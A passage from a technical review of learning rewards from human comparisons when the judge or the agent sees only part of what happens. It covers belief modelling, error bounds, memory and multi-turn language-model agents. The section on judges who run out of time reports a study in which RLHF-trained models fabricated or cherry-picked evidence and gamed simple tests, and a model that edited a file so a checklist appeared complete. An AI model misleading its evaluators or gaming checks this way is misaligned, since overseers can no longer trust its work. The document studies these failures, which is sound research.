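where Q depends on how well the judge's beliefs separate the possible trajectories. The error shrinks in proportion to ρ, but Q can be large. In the example with the blurred view, underestimating the judge's reliability by five percentage points would give a gap of 4.3 in place of 3. If the judge were right 90% of the time, the same mistake would give only 3.4.

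Better evidence would remove the need to model the judge's belief. In the grasping example, the judge could compare footage from a second camera that shows whether each grasp is real. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few labour-intensive judgements based on a full view with many easier ones based on a partial view, or letting the judge ask the agent about what happened out of sight. Asking the agent would require a way to get truthful answers, which is an unsolved problem. Their model also leaves out agents that describe their work to the judge, such as an assistant that reports rising investments while losing money.

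### Beliefs as lists of features

Nobody who watches a robot assigns probabilities to every possible sequence of states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is simple or contains a security flaw. A trajectory has a true strength λᵢ for each feature i, and the judge believes in a strength εᵢ, which may be wrong. If the judge gives feature i a value of Rᵢ, then

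true return = Σ λᵢRᵢ

return as the judge sees it = Σ εᵢRᵢ

A feature can describe a whole trajectory, as in the linear preference models that many of the proofs use, so the return doesn't have to be a sum of per-step rewards.

This version also covers judges who see everything but don't understand it. In one example, a person reviews four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Since the flaw never affects a score, the learner could give it any value, including a positive one. Adding a piece of code in which the reviewer notices such a flaw would settle its value. If that code scores −4 and otherwise similar code without a visible flaw scores 1, the flaw must be worth −5. The learner can then also mark down the code with the missed flaw, provided the learner knows that the flaw is there and that the reviewer missed it.

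The ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible trajectory are a weighted combination of features the judge inferred from some observation. This requires the judge to notice every kind of fault at least occasionally.

Knowing in advance what the judge could care about also helps a learner recover the return. In another example, a robot hand moves around a 2 × 2 grid and can press a button, and the judge sees only left-right positions and whether the hand presses. The learner can recover the return if it assumes that rotating or mirroring the scene doesn't change the reward, but not if it allows a different reward for pressing in each arrangement of hand and button.

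Lang and Forré also relax the requirement to know the judge's features exactly. A richer set of features is enough if a linear formula converts it into the judge's features, both for what happened and for what the judge believed. They propose taking these features from the internal activity of a large AI model. One version of the model would read what the judge saw and imitate the judge's understanding, perhaps because it is told to think like a typical evaluator or because it comes from an earlier stage of training. The learner would use this version to fit a value for each feature to the judge's feedback, then apply the same values to a version that reads the full record.

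If the judge's only limitation is a restricted view, the two versions can be the same model, and the proposal becomes a small change to ordinary training. The reward model would take only the judge's observations as input while it learns from the judge's answers, then take the complete trajectory when it scores the agent. Lang and Forré haven't tested this. Their theory mainly assumes that the judge gives each observation a numerical score. Comparisons leave an unknown constant in the scores, which may turn into different errors for different trajectories when the learner switches to complete trajectories.

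### Judges who run out of time

Real judges can be misled even when nothing is hidden from them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check answers too complex to verify fully in the time allowed. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to test it.

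The team compared each model before and after reinforcement learning. They used two reward models for the questions, one trained on general chatbot preferences and one trained on judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise, because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval by judges | Judges' error rate, before and after |
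|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than chance. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the judges accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. The trained models made up or selectively quoted evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed simple tests.

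Approval and overestimation rose without the work getting better, which fits the definition of deceptive inflation if the untrained model serves as the reference. But the study doesn't test the full theory, because the judges evaluated the models only after training and nobody tried to correct the reward for what the judges were likely to miss. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers from the models' internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did no better than chance, which is a reason for caution about proposals that depend on reading such activity.

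Lang and Forré mention two other experiments from 2024 in which programs acted as judges. In one, the judge couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In the other, a language model altered a file so that a checklist appeared complete.

A judge may also see and understand everything an agent did but misjudge its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) argues that this uncertainty about the future can misdirect training in the same way as a restricted view.

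Correcting people's beliefs about an agent may be easier than modelling them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) studies what people believe about an agent's abilities, which can affect whether they prefer a risky plan to a safe one. In an experiment, giving people information beforehand changed both their beliefs about the agent and their preferences. Simulations showed that wrong beliefs about an agent's abilities can lead to worse policies. The study didn't train an agent on the human answers from start to finish, which would have required many more answers.

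## When the agent sees only part of its surroundings, from 2024

A robot in front of a closed door can push it or leave it alone. Pushing earns 1 point if the door is unlocked and loses 1 point if it is locked, while leaving it alone earns 0. The camera shows the same picture whether or not the door is locked. In one episode, the robot has heard the lock click open, and its belief that the door is unlocked is 0.9. In another, it has heard nothing, and the belief is 0.2. The expected reward for pushing is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the first episode and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 in the second.

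A memoryless reward model, which takes only the current picture as input, must give both pushes the same reward. If the two histories are equally common, its best estimate is the average, 0.1. A robot trained on that estimate pushes every door and earns an average of 0.1 points per door, while a robot that remembered the click would push only after hearing it and earn 0.4. Researchers call this problem aliasing. Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve it, because that only makes the estimate of 0.1 more precise.

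In this setting, the agent lacks information about its surroundings, and both its reward model and its policy have to take account of what happened earlier. Lang and colleagues studied a different case, in which the judge sees less than the agent.

### When a best policy exists

When the state is hidden and the past matters, a best policy may not exist. Most proofs about preferences assume a Markov decision process and a reward function behind the judge's answers. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) drops both assumptions. Its Direct Preference Process consists of a finite set of observations, a finite set of actions, a fixed number of steps, an environment and a preference relation. The probability of each new observation may depend on the entire history. The preference relation compares probability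 distributions over complete trajectories, which is what a policy produces when outcomes are uncertain. A policy is optimal if, after every history that can occur, no other policy leads to a better distribution.

Even if the judge can compare any two distributions and its preferences are never circular, there may be no policy that is best at every moment. Suppose an agent acts twice, each time pressing a button or not, and a coin toss follows each action. The judge likes presses if the episode is certain to have begun with no press followed by heads, and dislikes them otherwise. Before the first toss, heads is not certain, so the best plan is never to press. If the agent follows this plan and the first toss lands heads, pressing becomes the better choice for the second action.

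The missing condition is consistency. If B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with some probability and C otherwise must be at least as good as the same lottery with A in place of B. The judge of the coin tosses violates this, because the possibility of tails reverses what the judge wants after heads. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that when preferences are complete, transitive and consistent, an optimal policy exists and doesn't need to act at random. An optimal policy is also easy to recognise in principle, because a policy is optimal if changing a single action after any one history never improves the outcome.

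A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that a reward function can express the preferences only if two stronger conditions hold. First, mixing a third outcome equally into two options never erases a preference between them. Second, whenever B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. The second condition fails for a delivery company that wants the lowest possible risk of a crash and, among equally safe policies, the fastest. The company ranks a safe, slow trip between a crash and a safe, fast trip. Any lottery between those two that includes a chance of a crash is worse than the slow trip, and one with no chance of a crash is better. Even a history-dependent reward would give a crash a finite penalty, so taking a small enough risk of a crash to save a few minutes would increase the expected reward.

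The paper's main result is that the company's goal still has an optimal policy. The practical importance of this result is less clear. With finitely many observations, actions and steps, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so a high enough penalty for crashes would make the same policy optimal in any one environment. The theorem also assumes preferences between whole distributions, but a person normally compares two things that actually happened.

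Colaço Carr and colleagues also work out when limited memory is enough. An optimal policy with a given memory exists exactly when, for every group of same-length histories that the agent can't tell apart using that memory, at least one action is optimal after all of them. At the door, the robot should push after one history and not after the other, so a memoryless policy can't be optimal. If the beliefs were 0.9 and 0.6, pushing would be worth 0.8 and 0.2. A memoryless reward model would still get both values wrong, but the robot would do the right thing.

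That test is hard to carry out because it requires knowing the optimal actions. A more practical condition is that histories with the same memory lead to the same probabilities for the next observation, and that the next memory can be computed from the current memory, the new action and the new observation. If the preferences also depend only on how often the agent takes each action with each memory, an optimal policy with that memory exists. The paper calls the condition on the memory strong. The last four frames of a video game often fail it. An exact belief meets it, since the belief determines the probabilities for the next observation, and the belief and that observation together determine the next belief.

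### Fitting rewards to beliefs

An exact belief requires an exact model of the environment, which a robot rarely has. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, calculate how much an imperfect model harms the reward that a system learns from comparisons. (In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF*, the hidden part was an internal state of the judge, and the agent could see the environment.) Their method has four steps:

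1. Learn a POMDP model, meaning the probabilities of transitions and observations, from recorded observations and actions.
2. Go through each compared trajectory and use the learned model to update the belief after every step.
3. Describe each step by features averaged over the belief. At the door, a push with a belief of 0.9 counts as 0.9 pushes of an unlocked door and 0.1 pushes of a locked one.
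4. Add up the features along each trajectory, and fit one weight per feature to the judge's choices with the Bradley–Terry model.

With weights of 1 and −1, the push scores 0.8, as it should.

The theory assumes that the judge's choices depend on these sums, calculated with the true model and the belief the agent could have had at each moment. A push at 0.9 therefore counts as 0.8 whether the recording then shows the door opening or staying shut. This is similar to the general regret model, in which luck doesn't affect a decision's score. The assumption fails if a judge who has watched the door stay shut scores the push as a failure, as may well happen.

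A wrong model produces wrong beliefs, these produce wrong features, and fitting the features to the judge's choices produces wrong weights. The step from model to beliefs needs the most care, because each belief builds on the previous one and errors could accumulate over a long episode. Bayesian updating can even magnify them. Suppose one robot believes with probability 0.01 that a machine is broken and another with probability 0.02. If both hear a noise that is 50 times as likely from a broken machine as from a working one, their beliefs rise to 0.34 and 0.51.

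Zolnouri and Cayci prove that errors don't accumulate without limit if

α = (1 − κP)(4 − 3κΦ) < 1

κP measures how quickly the effect of past states fades. It is the smallest total overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two states under the same action. It is 1 if the next state doesn't depend on the current one, and 0 if some pair of states can never lead to the same next state under some action. κΦ is the smallest overlap between the observation probabilities of any two states, so a low κΦ means that at least some observations are very informative. If the condition holds and the wrong model adds an error of at most e per step, the expected error of the belief never exceeds e/(1 − α).

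The table gives α for several combinations. The guarantee applies only where the value is below 1.

| κP | κΦ = 0.9 | κΦ = 0.5 | κΦ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 2.50 | 3.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.75 | 2.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.25 | 1.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The first row covers deterministic dynamics, except where every state leads to the same next state, and the condition always fails for this row. It also fails for the door, because a lock that nobody touches stays as it is. Even if the lock had a 5% chance of changing at every step, κP would be only 0.1, and the condition would hold only if κΦ were above 0.96, which would make the robot's observations nearly useless. Zolnouri and Cayci's example has four states and a κP of 0.71, which means that any two states lead to largely the same places. With a κΦ of 0.32, α is 0.88, so the belief error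 could reach about eight times the error of a single step.

The observations become more informative from left to right along a row, and the condition gets harder to meet. This is a weakness of the proof technique, which has to allow for magnification like that in the broken-machine example. The condition is strictest when every observation reveals the state, even though a robot that knew what the observations meant would then have the right belief immediately. The authors say the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that it can be too cautious when dynamics are nearly deterministic. Yet memory is most useful in those environments. For example, a click heard a minute ago matters only because the lock is still in the same position.

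### Three sources of error

The main theorem bounds the error in the learned weights by three terms. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are

√d / (ρ√N) + TBε/√ζ + R√ζ

The first term is the ordinary statistical error from fitting d weights to N comparisons. The second comes from the average belief error ε over trajectories of T steps. The third comes from a small constant ζ that the proof adds to keep the calculation stable. B is the maximum size of a step's features, and R is the maximum size allowed for the weights.

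More comparisons shrink only the first term, the statistical error. The proof sets ζ roughly in proportion to ε, which makes the other two terms proportional to √ε, so halving them requires beliefs that are four times as accurate. Once the statistical error is smaller than these terms, improving the model of the environment is more useful than collecting more comparisons from the judge.

Even with perfect beliefs, long trajectories require many more comparisons than short ones. The number needed for a given statistical error grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve. As in the earlier proofs, ρ shrinks exponentially with the trajectory length T. With the settings of the paper's experiment, going from 10 to 20 steps lowers ρ from 0.105 to 0.018, which raises the number of comparisons about 35-fold.

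In the theorem's measure of error, an error in a feature's weight counts in proportion to how much the compared trajectories differed in that feature. If no pair differed in how often the robot pushed a locked door, the theorem guarantees only that the weight for doing so lies within the limit R, which the method had imposed from the start. A corollary converts the result into a bound on the value of a policy, but this bound is never tighter than what the limit R already implies. It divides by √ζ, so its third term alone contributes 2BR/(1 − γ), and the values under any two permitted sets of weights can't differ by more than that.

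The experiments test each link in the chain separately, always with artificial data. In the first, the team built environments with 20 hidden states and compared beliefs from the true model with those from a slightly wrong one over 25 steps. The belief error rose at first and then levelled off. It was larger when α was closer to 1 and grew roughly in proportion to the model error. These results agree with the theory.

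The second experiment used expectation–maximisation to learn the model itself. This method estimates the hidden states with the current model, adjusts the model to fit them better, and repeats. With 80,000 trajectories of 200 steps, plus 25,000 more to set up the calculation, 20 rounds reduced the error in the model to 42% of its starting value. The team had selected five environments that met the theory's conditions. The method also has to start with a model close to the true one.

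In the third experiment, the team added controlled errors to the features and fitted weights to between 10 and 50,000 simulated comparisons. The error in the weights fell as comparisons increased, and was generally larger when the beliefs were less accurate. Part of the second effect comes from how the error is measured, since ζ grows with ε and the same mistake can count up to 2.7 times as much at the highest belief error as at the lowest. When the error was measured by ordinary distance, the curves for different belief errors sometimes crossed. The measured errors stayed below the theoretical bound, but no other result was possible, because the limit on the weights keeps the error below 4.5 and the last two terms of the bound add up to about 8 even in the most favourable setting.

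No agent learned to act in any of these experiments. Zolnouri and Cayci leave policy optimisation to future work, and in their proofs they compare beliefs on histories already recorded. A robot that acts on a wrong belief may end up in situations absent from those recordings. Exact beliefs also soon require too much computation as the number of states grows. With 20 states, an update takes a few hundred multiplications. A building with 30 doors, each locked or unlocked, has about a billion possible states, and an update takes roughly a billion squared multiplications. Zolnouri and Cayci suggest using the structure of the problem, such as the fact that most locks don't affect each other, or tracking a sample of likely states.

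### Memory that learns the wrong things

Practical systems usually don't compute an explicit belief. Instead, a recurrent network or a transformer learns to summarize the history, as in the return models of Early and colleagues and DeepMind's agents in the simulated house. Zolnouri and Cayci point out that any method of estimating beliefs could replace theirs if its average error is known to be small. Training a network only to predict a judge's choices doesn't guarantee that it will meet this condition.

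The reward model and the policy also need to store different information. Suppose the robot has been told that the left-hand corridor is blocked, and the judge cares only whether a parcel arrives. The reward model doesn't need to store the warning, because the warning doesn't affect the judge's choices, but the policy needs it to deliver the parcel. Passing the reward model's memory to the policy, as Early and colleagues did, works when only the judge's standard is hidden. In a true POMDP, the policy needs its own memory, or a shared one that is also trained to predict the robot's next observation.

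Memory can also hurt performance. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built ten games, each in two versions with the same rules and controls, one that shows everything and one that hides something. They trained agents with seven kinds of memory, and when nothing was hidden, agents with each kind did worse on average than agents without memory. This effect can't be seen from scores alone. Two architectures averaged 0.469 and 0.471 on the games with hidden information, but the first was 0.09 better at making up for what was hidden and lost the same amount to the general difficulty of training a memory.

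The team then measured which earlier screens influenced an agent's estimate of how well it was doing. In the fully visible games, only the current screen should matter. But screens from the first two thirds of an episode considerably influenced the estimate in every game and with every architecture, even though the agents had a connection that let them bypass the memory. The researchers call this value smearing. Adding noise to a single earlier frame, or shuffling the first few, could change an agent's actions much later.

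These agents learned from game scores. An agent trained on preferences might be more vulnerable because its reward model also has a memory, so one misleading moment could distort both the reward and the policy for the rest of the episode. Something similar happened to a return model in Early and colleagues' key task, where the model's memory drifted from "no key" to "key" while the agent waited.

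A simpler memory may avoid some of these difficulties. The most basic kind is a window that holds the last m observations, but the number of possible windows grows exponentially with m. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, replace it with a running average:

zₜ = λzₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)yₜ

Here yₜ is the current observation, written as a list of zeros with a single 1, and λ sets how slowly old observations fade. A memory trace gives recent observations more weight, so it preserves the order of events, which the plain averages in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* and *PrefO2O* discard. With λ = 0.5, scanning a brick and then stacking it leaves weights of 0.25 for the scan and 0.5 for the stack. Reversing the order swaps the weights. Eberhard and colleagues prove that under mild conditions no two different finite histories have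 the same trace.

The main example is the T-maze, a standard test of memory. An agent sees a signal in the first square, walks down a corridor of identical-looking squares, and has to turn up or down at the end according to the signal. A window has to be as long as the corridor, so with four possible observations and ten squares, there are about a million different windows. For memory traces, the theoretical measure of how hard the task is to learn grows only as the cube of the corridor's length, which is about a thousand for ten squares, leaving out constants. The signal has to fade slowly for this to work. With λ = 0.9, it still has a weight of 0.035 after ten steps, compared with 0.0005 for λ = 0.5.

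In tests, agents with memory traces could handle much longer corridors than agents with windows. The researchers made the window as long as the corridor and chose λ to suit the corridor's length. In an unfamiliar building, though, there would be no way to know in advance how long a robot has to remember something. The agents in these tests, too, learned from rewards.

Direct tests of preference-based learning under partial observability seem to be rare. A brief search found no study that trains a policy from comparisons and evaluates it on a standard memory benchmark, such as the ten-square T-maze in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025). A task described as a POMDP doesn't necessarily test memory. For example, *VLM-AR3L* (2026) describes its task as a POMDP, but its machine judge compares single images because such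 judges are less reliable with several images or video.

The T-maze would work well for testing whether a failure comes from the reward model or the policy. Without memory, a reward model can't distinguish a correct turn from a wrong one, and a policy would turn the wrong way half the time even with a perfect reward. The test would compare agents trained with memory in one, both or neither. The judge would have to watch complete runs, since a clip of the final turn doesn't include the signal that indicates the correct direction.

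### Language model agents over many turns

Language models increasingly work as agents that search the web, run programs and ask users questions over many turns. Their text history serves as a memory, so aliasing is less of a problem as long as the whole history fits in the model's input. Much is still hidden from them, including the contents of a database and what the user really wants. Zolnouri and Cayci give a user's goals and beliefs as their motivating example of a hidden state. Wang and colleagues did not test whether language models also spread value over irrelevant history.

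The simplest way to train such an agent on preferences is to apply direct preference optimisation to complete trajectories. The loss is the usual one, with the log-probabilities summed over everything the agent writes across all turns. The sums exclude tool results because their probabilities are the same under the trained policy and the original model.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) uses this approach and finds it stable, but warns that it gives only coarse supervision. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls and only the 14th is wrong. Turns cancel out only if they are identical in the preferred and rejected trajectories, so if the preferred trajectory took a different route from the start, training lowers the probability of all 20 calls with equal weight.

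Luck causes a further problem. The derivation of direct preference optimisation assumes that the model writes the whole response itself, but an agent doesn't control what a website returns. If a page loads in one run and fails in another, a judge will probably prefer the first. Training then discourages everything the agent did after the failure, even if it dealt with the failure as well as possible. Agents trained on rewards have a similar problem. *Turn-PPO* (2025) explains that a widely used method gives every token in a trajectory the same credit, based on how the whole trajectory scored against others for the same question. Events outside the agent's control make these scores noisier. *Turn-PPO* instead treats each turn as one action and trains a separate network to estimate values, the kind of extra component that direct preference methods were meant to avoid.

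*Agentic-DPO* (2026) narrows the comparison to single actions. It starts from recordings of an expert and trains the agent on preferences between actions, without new runs in the environment or a reward model. It presents the same trajectory in several formats to keep the agent from learning superficial features of any one format. Small models improved at using tools, at long tasks with a user and at operating web pages. The idea is close to the action rankings of 2011, which used repeated simulations to find which action was better in the long run. Expert recordings take less computation, but they don't show what would have happened after a different action.

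Other training pairs come from editing. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) shortens an agent's trajectory without changing the final answer, and labels the edited version as the better one. Training on pairs from five editing methods made the agents much cheaper to run. Pairs from a sixth method, which supplied by far the most, moved the model so far from its usual behaviour that training diverged. Starting from a model that had already learned from edited trajectories preserved accuracy better but reduced running costs less. These pairs take no human time to make, but they teach the agent only to be brief, since both versions end in the same answer.

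### Which histories to compare, and who judges

A system can't ask a judge about a hidden state directly. It can only choose histories after which that state is more or less likely, and the choice matters a great deal. Let x be the reward for pushing an unlocked door and y the reward for pushing a locked one. If every push in the data happened at a belief of 0.9, the comparisons reveal only that

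0.9x + 0.1y = 0.8

The true values of 1 and −1 fit, but so do 0 and 8, which would make the robot look for locked doors. Lang and colleagues' judge, who couldn't tell a real grasp from a fake one, left the learner with the same kind of equation. This case is easier to solve because pushes at other beliefs provide a second equation. Pushes at a belief of 0.2 give 0.2x + 0.8y = −0.6, and only the true values satisfy both equations.

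The beliefs have to differ widely. If the data put the value of the second push too high by 0.1, the estimate of y is off by 0.13. If the second group of pushes had happened at a belief of 0.8, the same mistake would put y off by 0.9. The algorithm in *Dueling RL* chooses queries by uncertainty, so it would favour widely differing beliefs if its features were based on beliefs. Zolnouri and Cayci analyse a fixed set of comparisons, so they don't consider which ones to collect. Collecting comparisons with widely differing beliefs may also require a robot to act against its own interest, by pushing doors that it believes are locked.

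All these calculations assume that the judge scores a push by the agent's own belief. A judge who sees less than the agent will misjudge some behaviour in the ways Lang and colleagues describe. If the judge sees more, the answers are correct but mislead a learner that doesn't know what the judge saw. The robot in the earlier example learned from such answers to turn left without looking.

A reward model can correct for this if the recordings include what the judge saw. Recording that is straightforward in a simulator, where the program stores the position of every lock. But a person watching a real robot may know that a colleague locked the door that morning, even though the data doesn't include it.
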